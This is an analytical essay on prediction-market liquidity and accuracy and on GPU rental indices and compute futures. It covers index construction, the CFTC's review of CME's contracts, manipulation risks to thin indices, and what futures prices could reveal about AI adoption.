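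Tetlock blames people who don't withdraw their standing offers from the order book when news arrives. During an event, just after a burst of trading, traders who accepted such offers earned an average of 1.1% on sports contracts and 1.4% on financial ones, at the expense of those who had made them. A deep order book then slows the price's response to news, because traders who have heard the news must use up all the old offers before the price can move. Before an event began, when there was little news, people who accepted standing offers tended to lose money, so the offers helped keep prices accurate.

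This may not apply to AI contracts, for two reasons. First, Tetlock excluded observations with spreads above ten points, or with less than $100 of depth or past volume, because he didn't think these markets had well-established prices. His illiquid markets were therefore not very illiquid, and the invented B200 order book with a six-cent spread would have fallen into his thinnest group. Second, traders in one-day contracts get most of their news for free, from a scoreboard or a stock ticker. If thin trading reduces accuracy mainly because nobody pays for research, contracts that need little research would show little of that effect.

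The American elections of 2024 provide some evidence in the other direction. According to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026), Kalshi was more accurate than every poll-based model in the national, state and Senate races, but accuracy suffered in some other markets because low volume reduced the incentive to trade. This is what the theory predicts. Still, contests decided on the same night are closely related, so it is hard to distinguish the effect of low volume from bad luck.

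### Small markets inside companies and sciences

Small markets can be useful even if more trading would improve them. Tetlock lists Google, Hewlett-Packard, Intel and Microsoft among the companies that ran internal markets, where employees traded on matters such as sales and product launch dates. He cites Kay-Yut Chen and Charles Plott (2002), who found that market prices predicted printer sales better than a company's official expert forecasts. Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) used markets to estimate whether published scientific findings would replicate. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (Rasooly and Rozzi, 2025) lists that study among those in which prices predicted outcomes at least as well as alternatives such as expert polls.

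The traders in these markets already knew a good deal about the question, and in Kyle's model a thin market can do well when that is true. However, the studies compare markets with other ways of forecasting, not thin markets with busy ones, so they don't show whether a company would have got better forecasts from ten times as many traders.

### Calibration by subject and horizon

Comparing markets on different subjects is another way to check whether volume matters. Le measured calibration in 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that it depends heavily on the contract's subject and remaining time.

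Le summarizes calibration by a slope. A slope of 1 means that prices match the frequency of outcomes, leaving aside any general tilt toward yes or no. Prices are too close to 50 cents if the slope is above 1, and too extreme if it is below 1. Raising the odds implied by the price to the power of the slope gives the corrected odds. For political contracts a week before they close, the slope is 1.83, so contracts trading at 70 cents, which implies odds of 7 to 3, pay out about 83% of the time.

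| Subject on Kalshi | Median trades per market | Slope, 2 days to 1 week before close | Slope, over 1 month before close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 127 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 76 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 74 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 60 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Finance | 38 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Cryptocurrency | 35 | 1.12 | 1.36 |

Political contracts have the most trades per market but are among the worst calibrated, which suggests that volume isn't the main influence on calibration. Cryptocurrency contracts have about a quarter as many trades, and their calibration slopes are much closer to 1. The pattern is similar on Polymarket, where political markets had a median of 443 trades and an average slope of 1.45, while sports markets had a median of 64 trades and an average slope of 1.06.

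Subjects differ in many ways besides volume, so the table doesn't show that trading harms calibration. Many political contracts also depend on the same few elections. Le estimates that about half of the variation in slopes is noise, under cautious assumptions about how related contracts move together. Still, the table is evidence against trusting a market just because it is heavily traded.

Prices were also more compressed toward 50 cents when the outcome was further away. Averaged over subjects and trade sizes, the slope rose from 0.99 in the last hour before closing to 1.32 more than a month before. Many AI milestone contracts run for months, but anyone who made their prices more extreme to compensate would have to guess which subject they resembled. Le has no separate category for AI, and the long-horizon slopes range from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports.

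### Moving the price at random

Thin markets are clearly vulnerable to people who want to move the price. Rasooly and Rozzi showed this in an experiment on Manifold, a site where people trade with play money that they could convert into donations to charity. They chose 817 yes/no markets on politics, sport, AI and other subjects, with an average of 27 traders each. For each market, they chose at random whether to buy yes until the price rose by five percentage points, buy no until it fell by five, or do nothing.

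The researchers' trades raised prices in one group of markets and lowered them in another, which put the two groups ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after a month and 5.6 after 60 days. Because the researchers assigned markets to the two groups at random, the remaining gap was the effect of their trades.

Other traders corrected the price faster in busier markets:

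| Type of market | Share of the push undone after a week |
|---|---|
| More traders than the median | 33% |
| Fewer traders than the median | 17% |
| Higher volume in the previous 24 hours | 51% |
| Lower volume in the previous 24 hours | 19% |
| Higher total volume | 31% |
| Lower total volume | 19% |

The difference for total volume could be due to chance, and the evidence for the number of traders is only a little stronger. The evidence is clearest for recent volume, which makes sense because a market that people traded heavily last year may have nobody watching it now. But Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign traders or volume at random, so something else about the markets might explain even this difference.

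A follow-up in 110 markets used a currency that people could redeem for dollars. The researchers moved prices by four points, at an average cost of about $16, and other traders again only partly reversed the change within a week. The correction may have been faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

In their model, a price might not fully return even after everyone has had time to react, because traders have limited money and dislike risk. In one simulation, eleven traders' estimates of an event's probability are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 50 to 55 cents. Each trader responds by buying less yes or more no, but together they undo only about 40% of the push. If the traders adopt the market price as their own estimate, they undo none of it.

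For a thin market to combine what its traders know, they have to learn from one another's orders, but they may mistake a random order for news. An outside estimate helps them tell the difference. When Metaculus, a forecasting platform, carried the same question, Manifold traders had undone 47% of the push after a week, compared with 23% when it didn't. This difference is statistically weak, but it is in the direction the model predicts.

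### When manipulators help

Earlier research suggested that manipulation would mostly fail. Rasooly and Rozzi describe an experiment by Colin Camerer (1998), who placed large bets at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds seemed to disappear within around 20 minutes. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, a 2009 paper by Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea, argued that manipulation can even make prices more accurate. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) explains that people who push the price away from the truth create a profit for whoever corrects it, which attracts informed traders.

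In the terms of Kyle's model, a manipulator is another noise trader, whose losses pay for other traders' research. This argument and the Manifold results can both be right, because traders stood to make very little by correcting the prices in the experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market where moving the price by five points would have cost more than 200 units of play money, about $2. Suppose they spent the full $2 to push a contract from 50 to 55 cents, and one trader knew that 50 was correct. Under Manifold's pricing formula, she could expect to make about ten cents by pushing it back. Few people would check a market for that little. In the follow-up, she could have expected to make about 60 cents by reversing a typical $16 trade at a similar price.

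A trader will probably correct a manipulated price if they suspect the change was baseless, can find out the right price for less than the profit from correcting it, and have the money and permission to trade. *Prediction markets and the need for “dumb money” as well as “smart money”* (2024), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that markets also go wrong when too few people bet for fun, because informed traders then can't win enough from them to cover the platform's fees.

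A contract on next week's B200 rent is relatively well protected against mispricing. If its price jumps for no reason, a trader can look up the current rent and bet that the price will fall back, although this doesn't help if someone has manipulated the rent index itself. A contract on an unannounced AI model is much more exposed, because outsiders who suspect that whoever pushed the price up works at the lab won't bet against the new price.

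A large market isn't necessarily protected from manipulation either. Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests that moving the price by a given number of points would have a longer-lasting effect in a very large market, because reversing the change would cost more. They add that other traders are more likely to read an expensive trade as a sign of new information. They haven't tested this, and doing so would be expensive. Their prediction conflicts with the hope that professional traders would correct the price quickly when large profits were available.

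### Better quotes without better forecasts

Exchanges often respond to thin trading by recruiting professional market makers or paying people to post offers. This can make a market look much more liquid, but there is little reason to expect its forecasts to improve as much, because a program can post offers without using any information about AI.

*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) proposes a way to study this. It separates three things that people tend to treat as one: official market makers, payments for posting offers, and automated trading. It predicts that all three will improve the prices at which people can trade, but that forecasting accuracy may improve less. It also predicts that slower traders may lose out when news arrives. For instance, the spread on an inflation contract might be narrow all morning but offer little benefit to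 anyone who reacts to the official figure a few seconds late.

Dalen demonstrates the method on 320 simulated markets. As Dalen acknowledges, these results provide no evidence for the prediction, because the simulation's design already allows some kinds of liquidity to reduce trading costs much more than they improve calibration. The paper is useful because it sets out what a real study would need to measure, including Brier scores and the prices that different groups of traders actually get.

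Tetlock's results give some independent reason to take the prediction seriously. Greater depth could even slow the price's response to news if the new offers come from people who forget to withdraw them. Professional market makers should be better at withdrawing outdated offers than the amateurs he studied, so the harm may be smaller. Still, a narrower spread on Kalshi's compute contracts would not by itself show that their prices had become better forecasts.

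### Volume, traders and knowledge

Volume, the number of traders and the presence of informed traders usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects accuracy. Chen and colleagues come closest to isolating the role of knowledge. They compared 6,150 Manifold markets that users created about their own futures (such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday) with 6,272 that other users created about outside events. Both kinds were small, with a median of nine traders for the personal questions and 12 for the others, not counting the market's creator.

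The final prices of the personal markets overstated the chance of yes by 4.4 percentage points, compared with 0.9 points for the other markets. Part of the gap came from differences in price levels and in who created the markets, but about two points remained after Chen and colleagues adjusted for either difference alone. The personal markets had about a quarter of the others' trading volume, which may have contributed to the gap.

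The evidence on who corrected the price suggests more directly that accuracy depended on what traders knew. The people whose plans the markets were about supplied 38% of the eventual price movement toward the outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of ordinary markets. Other traders who had dealt with the person before were no better than strangers at picking the winning side. Correcting the prices for being too optimistic on average improved later forecasts by only 1.5%, because the main problem was that the prices did not distinguish the people who would succeed from those who would not. Having more strangers trade would probably not have solved that problem.

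A contract on when a lab will release its next model has much the same structure, except that the exchange may bar employees who know the lab's plans from trading. More traders would make the price harder to manipulate, but they would not supply the information those employees have.

The best-supported benefit of trading volume is that people correct a disturbed price sooner when they have been trading the contract recently. The evidence that volume improves accuracy in ordinary conditions is weak, and Tetlock's results suggest the opposite. Having more traders also seems to help against manipulation, although a dozen can be enough to keep prices free of a large average bias. The theoretical case is strongest for informed traders, and Chen and colleagues provide some support for it, but researchers can rarely observe what each trader knew and have to infer it from the size, timing or success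 of people's trades.

The thinnest contracts remain largely unstudied. Le dropped markets with fewer than ten trades, Rasooly and Rozzi required at least ten traders, and Qin and Yang required 30 trades for their accuracy comparison. These cutoffs are reasonable for getting reliable estimates, but they exclude contracts that almost nobody trades, including some on AI. The finding that illiquid markets can forecast well therefore shouldn't be extended to contracts that go weeks without a trade.

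## How reliable are GPU rental indices and the futures built on them?

Every contract on GPU rental prices pays out according to a published index, and more trading can't correct errors in that index. GPU rentals have no central marketplace to set an official price, so an index company has to collect prices from many sellers, decide which are comparable, and average those.

### From price lists to one number

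CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) is a draft that sets out a full method for an index of posted GPU rental prices. The company's oversight body has not approved it, but any index of posted prices needs rules of this kind.

CF Benchmarks would collect the prices that 15 providers post online and calculate the index every hour. It handles differences in contract length by counting only on-demand rentals, and it leaves out the hyperscalers. It divides the price of machines with several chips to get a rate for one H100. It removes duplicate listings, and when it can't retrieve a new price, it reuses the old one for up to 24 hours. It doesn't adjust for region. A provider that rents out H100s in three regions can contribute three separate prices to the average.

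CF Benchmarks uses two checks to remove outliers. It first drops any provider whose average price has moved by more than 33% since the last accepted figure, then any whose average is more than 60% away from the median of the remaining providers. If fewer than five providers are left, it repeats the previous index value. These limits will catch a misplaced decimal point, but not a provider that deliberately raises its prices by 20%.

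Each listing has the same weight in the final average, whether or not anyone is renting the machine. To stop one provider from dominating, CF Benchmarks caps each provider's weight at 25% and shares out the excess among the others in proportion to their listings. Here is an invented example with five providers:

| Provider | Listings | Price per hour | Weight before cap | Weight after cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
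| A | 50 | $2.50 | 50% | 25% |
| B | 24 | $3.00 | 24% | 36% |
| C, D and E together | 26 | $3.50 | 26% | 39% |

The cap raises the index from $2.88 to $3.07, although nobody has changed a price. Provider B ends up with 36% of the weight, well above the cap, because CF Benchmarks applies the cap once and doesn't check the new weights against it.

### Posted prices, completed deals and surveys

The indices behind the planned futures differ in what they count, and their publishers have not fully explained how. Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index in May 2025, using 3.5 million prices from rental platforms and adjusting for differences between H100 configurations. According to AIM Research's *Silicon Data’s Pitch to Make AI Costs Predictable*, those prices came from hyperscalers, neoclouds and private providers. But CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy* describes the index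 its futures will track as an average of on-demand rents at neoclouds only, and gives it the same Bloomberg code as the 2025 index, SDH100RT. Anyone comparing the 2026 figures with older ones would need to know whether the index stopped including hyperscaler prices.

It is also unclear how much of Silicon Data's input consists of prices that customers paid. Its launch announcement refers to pricing data, while dxFeed, which helps manage the indices, refers to transactional data. The difference matters because a provider can post a price that nobody pays.

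Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn say that Ornn's compute index was the first based exclusively on recorded transactions (Chowdhry, 2026, *Intercontinental Exchange and Ornn Launching Suite Of GPU Compute Futures Contracts*). Such an index reflects what people pay, but on a quiet day it may include only a few deals.

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines prices from hyperscalers, neoclouds and marketplaces with its analysts' surveys of contract prices. SemiAnalysis designed the average to limit jumps when the mix of sources changes, such as when an expensive provider joins the panel. For its one-year H100 index, it polls neoclouds and their customers. Surveys can cover long-term deals that are never posted online, but they depend on what respondents choose to disclose.

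Compute Desk supplies the indices for a new European futures market, and Bloomberg and Refinitiv distribute them. The market's launch announcement, Perpetuals.com's *Perpetuals Technology Powers First Compute Futures Market on an EU-Regulated Trading Venue* (2026), doesn't explain how Compute Desk collects or weights its prices.

Some index companies have ties to people who may trade on their figures. AIM Research reports that two trading firms, DRW and Jump Trading Group, led a $4.7 million investment in Silicon Data. Ornn has a different conflict of interest because, according to theCUBE, it both publishes an index and runs an exchange that matches buyers and sellers of computing capacity. Ornn's *The Financial Infrastructure for the AI Economy* advertises the two businesses together. Neither arrangement is evidence of misconduct, and trading firms are obvious investors in a company that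 sells market data. But other traders will want assurance that investors don't see the index early or influence how the company calculates it.

### One chip, several prices

An index's choice of providers can matter more than any rule about outliers. On 5 May 2026, *Reference Rates for GPU Compute Markets* (2026), from the little-known index publisher CCIR, gave hourly H100 rates of $6.88, $3.29 and $2.57 for three classes of provider. Averaging all three gives $4.25, while leaving out the most expensive class gives $2.93. Both averages could be accurate, but they measure prices across different sets of providers.

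Comparisons between companies are rougher because few of their figures are for the same day. For March 2026, SemiAnalysis lists its H100 spot index at $2.82 an hour, above its own $2.00 to $2.70 range for on-demand rentals. The investor Tunguz reports that Ornn's index for the B200, a newer and faster chip, was at $2.31 in early March. At face value, the B200 was cheaper on Ornn's index than the H100 was on SemiAnalysis's. Timing may explain part of the gap, since Ornn's B200 figure more than doubled to $4.95 within six weeks.

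The indices also move differently. *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, an unofficial guide, describes a chart from late May that showed Silicon Data's H100 index rising steadily and modestly, in stark contrast to Ornn's. Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* reports that Ornn's H100 figure peaked at $2.94 on 25 May, then fell by 3% to 9%. The smoother index isn't necessarily better, since providers may be slow to update their posted prices when the market moves. But an index of completed deals can jump because of one unusual customer.

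If a few unusual deals can move Ornn's index, some of the 10% median error in Kalshi's estimates of GPU rental prices may come from the index rather than the traders.

### The contracts and their delay

Kutler (2026) reports that CME and Silicon Data announced their plans for futures in May 2026, and that Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced futures on Ornn's indices the same month. On 11 August, CME Group (2026) set a launch date of 5 October for futures on the H100 and B200.

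Each CME contract covers one chip's rent for a month. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) lets traders negotiate deals of five or more contracts privately if they report them within 15 minutes. Five contracts cover only about $11,000 of rent at $3 an hour, so much of the trading could bypass the public order book. A thin order book would then understate trading volume, although outsiders would still see the prices of private deals a little later.

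Other exchanges have competing plans. Breen, in *Polymarket US Files AI Compute Contracts as CFTC Seeks Standards*, reports that Architect Financial Technologies is building an exchange for futures and options on GPU rents, and that ICE has a second project with a company called NATIVX, for futures that adjust the price of compute for energy. The position on 3 December 2026 was as follows:

| Exchange | Index provider | Product | Status |
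|---|---|---|---|
| CME | Silicon Data | H100 and B200 futures | Under CFTC review |
| ICE | Ornn | Futures on several chips | Announced |
| Kalshi | Ornn | Yes/no contracts | Trading |
| Polymarket US | Ornn | Yes/no contracts | Filed in August |
| PM MTF, Cyprus | Compute Desk | Compute futures | Open to members |

CME missed its October date because the CFTC wanted more time. The CFTC had requested comments on 21 August, due by 20 October. According to 金融界's *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (2026), the CFTC told CME on 21 September that the contracts raised "novel or complex" issues and extended its review by 45 days, to 9 November. 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, citing the Financial Times, then reported a further delay of at least 60 days, so trading could not start before early 2027. Sixty days from 9 November is 8 January, the date Perpetuals.com gives for the end of CME's review.

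The Cyprus market was the first to offer futures. Perpetuals.com, whose subsidiary runs the market's technology, announced on 3 December that professional traders who join as members could buy and sell them there. The company earns a share of the trading fees above a certain level. Its announcement gives no figures for volume or open interest (the number of contracts that traders currently hold), so it doesn't show that anyone has traded the futures. The startup Liquid Compute says it is arranging private swaps, but Breen notes that it has not publicly identified the company or country through which it does so.

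### The CFTC's doubts

American exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. For a cash-settled contract, CFTC guidance requires a settlement price that is reliable, public and timely, and that comes from a market liquid enough to resist manipulation.

The CFTC's preliminary view is that computing power may not meet this standard yet. It doubts that computing power is yet fungible, standardized or liquid enough to resemble the commodities that usually underlie futures. Most spending happens under private contracts, which buyers and sellers rarely disclose. Large firms may have enough pricing power to move the market or get better terms than everyone else. Prices also vary widely by provider, region and type of contract, so an hour on one company's B200 may not be interchangeable with an hour on another's.

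These problems don't necessarily rule futures out. The CFTC notes that other markets have faced similar ones, and mentions electricity, which buyers also can't store. The CFTC also asks in its request whether it should allow contracts that settle on data it can't observe or verify, which is a more difficult question. An index of posted prices is easy to check but may not reflect what anyone pays. An index of private deals may be closer to real prices, but a regulator would have to trust whoever collected the data or get access to the deals itself.

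The CFTC isn't neutral about this market. Breen quotes its chairman, Michael Selig, calling compute "essentially a digital oil" and saying he wants the benchmarks to be American. But a person familiar with the review told the Financial Times that the agency didn't want to let Wall Street rush it. It planned more meetings with the companies that compile the indices.

### How a provider could profit from a thin index

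Provider B in the earlier example has 36% of the index's weight. Suppose it buys 2,000 futures contracts that settle on that index, each the same size as CME's, while the index is at $3.07. On settlement day, it raises its posted price from $3.00 to $3.50. The 17% increase is well within CF Benchmarks' limits, and the new price doesn't look suspicious because C, D and E already charge $3.50.

The index rises by 0.36 × $0.50 = 18 cents. Each cent is worth $7.30 per contract, so B gains 18 × $7.30 × 2,000 = $262,800 on its 2,000 contracts. If B normally rents out 1,000 H100s on demand and every customer leaves for the day, it loses 1,000 × 24 × $3 = $72,000 in rental revenue. After about $14,000 in exchange fees, B makes roughly $177,000.

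Settling on the month's average index would make this harder, because B would have to keep its price high all month. If all its customers left, it would lose $2.19 million in rent. But customers who stayed would pay more, and the scheme would still be profitable if fewer than about a quarter left. Averaging therefore helps most when customers can easily switch providers, which they can't do during a shortage.

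A provider that has sold futures, for example to hedge against falling rents, can profit by lowering its posted price. If customers have already reserved all its machines, lowering the price for new on-demand rentals costs it nothing, but an index company that checks only posted prices would still count the change.

A provider can still move an index that uses completed transactions. Suppose an index averages five deals, two at $2.80 and three at $3.20, which gives $3.04. A provider that moves the two cheaper deals off the exchange raises the index to $3.20 without changing anyone's price. The CFTC asks about this tactic and about providers that refuse to trade while the index company is collecting prices.

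The numbers in this example favor the manipulator. CME's futures will settle on Silicon Data's index, where a single provider may carry much less weight. Buying 2,000 contracts in a new futures market would also be difficult, because the purchases would push up the futures price and reduce the gain. Thin futures trading therefore gives some protection against manipulation of the index. The danger is greatest if futures trading grows much faster than the set of rentals behind the index, because a small change in posted prices could then earn a large profit.

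Manipulation is illegal, but a provider could say it raised its prices because demand was strong. Investigators would need its trading records to show otherwise. The CFTC asks whether exchanges should have to share information with every provider whose prices enter an index. That would help, although a provider could still trade through another company.

### Kalshi and the charge of double standards

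*CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive, Terrence Duffy, questioned why his company's contracts needed a long review when Kalshi already offered a similar product. Kalshi lists weekly and monthly contracts on GPU rents up to a year ahead, and combines their prices into a forward curve, a series of expected rents for later dates. In August, Polymarket's American exchange filed contracts on Ornn's indices for five chips, including one that pays if the H100's rent is at least $2.50 on 15 March 2027. It used self-certification, in which an exchange declares that its contracts comply with the law instead of asking for approval first.

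Duffy has a point, since the rule against contracts that are easy to manipulate applies to both futures and yes/no bets. Yes/no contracts can be more tempting to manipulate than futures. Suppose the index of B200 rental prices is at $5.90 and a yes contract pays $1 if it reaches $5.91. Raising the index by one cent would earn the holder of a single future $7.30, but someone who had spent $4,000 on yes contracts at 40 cents each would make a profit of $6,000.

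The argument for treating the products differently is that Kalshi's GPU markets are so small that it is hard to buy enough contracts to make manipulating an index worthwhile, while CME wants to attract businesses and investment firms that trade in much larger amounts. This argument would no longer hold if Kalshi attracted the same customers. Kalshi's chief risk officer, Udesh Jha, has said that the forward curve could eventually support futures and options.

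Supporters of the futures also argue that the secrecy the CFTC complains about is a reason to create a public reference price. When CME announced its launch date, Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said that two companies buying identical GPU capacity could pay wildly different prices without knowing who had the better deal. The index may well help buyers negotiate, but futures that settle on it add no information about the private deals it misses. The futures would help reveal them only if they gave providers a reason to disclose more, and the CFTC asks whether they might instead worsen what providers publish.

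When the CFTC extended its review in September, Li called the extra scrutiny normal for a new market and said a later launch wouldn't change the need for the contracts. By 29 October, the agency had received more than 100 responses to its request, Srinivasan reports. Some critics object to the whole approach. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* quotes Kelly Littlepage, the founder of the trading company OneChronos, as saying that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity." He has a commercial reason to say so, because his company is seeking approval for a rival marketplace that accounts for differences between individual orders.

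### Futures on something nobody can store

Even with an accurate index, compute futures prices would not be pure forecasts of rent. If gold for delivery in a year costs much more than gold today, traders can buy it now, store it and sell it at the higher price, which keeps the two prices close. Nobody can store an hour of computing, so today's rent doesn't limit the price of futures for next year in the same way. According to Finance Magnates, a working paper based on data from Silicon Data and Ornn finds that compute futures prices instead reflect expected rent plus a risk premium.

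Long rental contracts set a looser limit on futures prices. If a year of futures cost more than a year's lease, a trader could lease the chips, sell the futures, and rent the chips out month by month. Traders can't easily do the reverse when futures are too cheap, which fits the paper's conclusion that long leases may provide only an upper bound. In a thin market, outsiders have little evidence of how much of a futures price is forecast and how much is risk premium.

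The contracts may also fit their users' needs poorly. For example, a company that rents H200s in one region might hedge with H100 futures. If its rent rises by $1 an hour while the H100 index rises by 30 cents, then over a 730-hour month it pays an extra $730 per chip and receives only $219 from one contract. A company that expects gaps of this size has little reason to trade, which would leave the market with fewer of the hedgers it needs.

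## What can the price of compute say about AI capabilities?

Even if the futures win approval, settle on an accurate index and attract plenty of traders, an outsider will still have to work out why their price changes. If the futures price for renting a B200 next year rises by a third, traders may expect AI systems to become more useful, or they may have heard that memory chips will be scarce.

### Bandi's argument

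Federico Bandi makes the best case for expecting compute prices to help reveal AI capabilities. In *(Early) AI Compute Asset Pricing* (2026), he argues that rents reflect both the cost of supplying compute and its value to customers, which depends on how productive AI applications are. Better AI should therefore raise what customers will pay. Futures prices would also reflect expectations, because someone with good reason to expect a jump in demand could buy next year's contracts and push up their price today.

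The market's size should also help. Bandi's estimate of the yearly value of compute services equals 1.4% to 4.0% of American GDP. If companies hedged even a small part of that spending, their orders could fund far more research than trading in a contract on a benchmark score would.

The claims about what futures would reveal concern AI adoption and spending, not what AI systems can do. Bandi's reasoning ends with the scale of AI adoption. The CFTC likewise expects futures to spread information about "general trends in AI adoption", and CME Group promises "a window into future AI spending".

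AI adoption can grow for years without any new capability. The investment firm Apollo (2026) describes coding as the first major business use of AI, with law, finance and health care only starting to use it widely. If law firms spend two years adopting today's models, compute rents could rise even if no model improves. Conversely, a lab could build a much more capable model and use it only for internal tests, which would add little to demand for compute.

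### What else moves rents

A single rental price can't separate these causes, but comparing several prices might. The predictions below are rough and assume that only one thing changes at a time.

| Cause | H100 against B200 | Near against distant months | Rents against model prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training | H100 may gain | Near months rise most, unless labs plan ever larger runs | Rents rise, model prices barely move |
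| More use of today's models | B200 gains if the models are large | All months rise if use keeps growing | Both rise, or sellers ration access |
| Shortage of chips or memory | Both rise, and old chips keep their value longer | Near months rise most, until factories expand | Rents rise first, model prices may follow |
| Shortage of power | B200 gains because it does more work per watt | Months before new power arrives rise most | Rents rise first, model prices may follow |
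| Newer chips | Both fall, and the H100 may stop being worth powering | Distant months fall most | Both fall |
| More capable models | B200 gains if the models are large | Distant months rise most if adoption takes time | Rents rise, and customers pay extra for the best models |
| Models that are cheaper to run | H100 gains if it can run them | Unclear, since lower costs may attract more users | Model prices fall, rents may go either way |

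A wave of training could raise the H100's rent relative to the GB300's, as in the first row, even though people associate training with the newest chips. SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can offer the best value for training. Newer systems built from 72 linked GB300 chips suit large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. A wave of small models that run well on old hardware could also raise the H100's relative rent.

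Relative prices are also noisy. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour on 28 November and the newer B300 at $10.85. Based on the weekly changes, the B300's premium over the B200 fell from about 27% to 14% in seven days. These are "implied" prices from a minor outlet, and they are much higher than most published rents, so the true change may have been smaller. Even so, such a large reported change in one week makes it hard to treat the premium as a measure of demand for the most advanced AI.

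*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute*, a 2026 paper on metering compute, describes a standard unit equal to one H100 running for an hour at 16-bit precision, with preset factors for converting other chips. A common unit is useful for billing, but if an exchange published only one price per unit, outsiders couldn't see whether customers were bidding for new chips or old ones.

Power affects rents mainly by limiting how many chips can run. A B200 draws about one kilowatt, so at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, its own electricity costs ten cents of a $6 hourly rent. Doubling the electricity price would add less than 2% to the rent. A two-year wait for a grid connection matters much more because it keeps finished chips out of use. The effect also depends on place. *Bits-to-Watts* (Billimoria and Byers, 2026) finds that estimates of the value of computing load vary widely by region, time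 and reliability.

Government and company policy can change prices without any change in technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, a rack of B300s sells for about $600,000 internationally but reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China. Nvidia has also reportedly told cloud companies that at least 51% of their services must go to non-Chinese customers. This requirement could raise rental prices for Chinese labs while leaving chips idle in Southeast Asia, where data centers struggle to find other tenants.

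Adding model prices is of limited help. In *AI Inference Hedging Infrastructure*, noblefx argues that token prices and GPU rents are only loosely linked. For example, Meta could move its Llama models to chips it designs itself, which would change its costs and perhaps its prices while GPU rents stayed the same.

The pattern that best fits more capable models is a rise in compute rents concentrated in distant months, while customers pay extra for the newest model and chip supply grows normally. Data on hours rented would also help. If rents rise because chips are scarce, people usually rent fewer hours than they otherwise would, but if demand has grown, rents and hours rise together. Even this combination shows only that people expect AI to be worth more to its users, and they could expect that because of a better sales force or a change in the law.

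### Reading the future from a futures price

Distant months matter most for this test, but their prices include a risk premium. The price today of a contract that settles in month T is

F(T) = E[S(T)] + π(T)

where E[S(T)] is the rent that traders expect in that month and π(T) is the risk premium. The Next Web's *AI compute becomes a tradable commodity on 5 October* told readers that CME's futures would show what traders think rents will be next year. That is exactly true only if the risk premium is zero.

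Suppose startups expect compute to cost $6.00 an hour next June but pay $6.50 for June futures because a price spike could bankrupt them. If they become more anxious and pay $6.80, while still expecting $6.00 on average, an outsider may mistake the extra 30 cents for news about demand.

Nobody can store computing time, so traders who expect a shortage next year can't stock up now. Today's rent therefore mainly reflects today's supply and demand. This strengthens Bandi's case for futures, because a price agreed now for next year's compute can include a forecast that today's rent doesn't.

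People can store chips, though. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) reports that the purchase price of an H100 rose from about $25,000 to over $40,000 during the 2023 shortage, and that speculators hoarded the chips. A chip's purchase price reflects years of expected rent, so it can respond to news about the future. But a new generation arrives every 18 to 24 months, so a chip that spends a year in a warehouse loses much of its value. *AI Token Futures Market* also warns that Nvidia, with more than 80% of the market, largely sets chip prices.

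Electricity is the closest precedent. Bandi cites a 2002 model by Hendrik Bessembinder and Michael Lemmon in which power producers and retailers trade forward contracts to steady their profits. The risk premium falls as the electricity price becomes more variable and rises as its distribution becomes more skewed toward large spikes. If compute is similar, futures prices will tend to overstate expected rents when people fear a severe shortage, which is also when outsiders will most want to learn from them.

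With private reservations of capacity, the seller may also go bankrupt before it delivers. *A Defaultable-Commodity Framework for Compute Capacity Contracts* (2026) treats a reservation as a claim on capacity that nobody can store, that becomes obsolete on a known schedule, and that a failing seller may never deliver. Buyers can't hedge all of these risks, so arbitrage doesn't determine a single price. A cheap three-year lease might reflect expectations of falling rents or doubts that the seller will deliver.

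Estimating the average premium by comparing futures prices with the rents that followed could take years. Suppose the true premium is 5% of the rent and unforeseen events move rents by 25% in a typical month. A researcher would need about 100 independent months of data, or more than eight years, to distinguish the premium from zero with ordinary statistical confidence. By then Nvidia would probably have replaced the B200 several times, and the premium would have changed.

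For these reasons, the existing forward curves are hard to interpret. Kutler reports that Silicon Data launched one in April 2026, and that the company's chief executive said it would begin to show what the market expects compute to cost. Kalshi's curves followed in July. According to The Block's *Crypto-style derivatives reach AI compute ahead of planned CME and ICE futures*, analysts at Bernstein put the B200 curve at $5.41, well below the chip's earlier peak of $7.39. Fortune (2026) found that Kalshi's curves implied fairly constant rents.

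Chips lose value as they age, by a sixth of their original value each year under straight-line depreciation over six years. If a flat curve is a sound forecast, traders expect demand to grow fast enough to cancel that loss. Otherwise, the curve may contain a risk premium of similar size, or the distant contracts may trade so rarely that their prices are stale.

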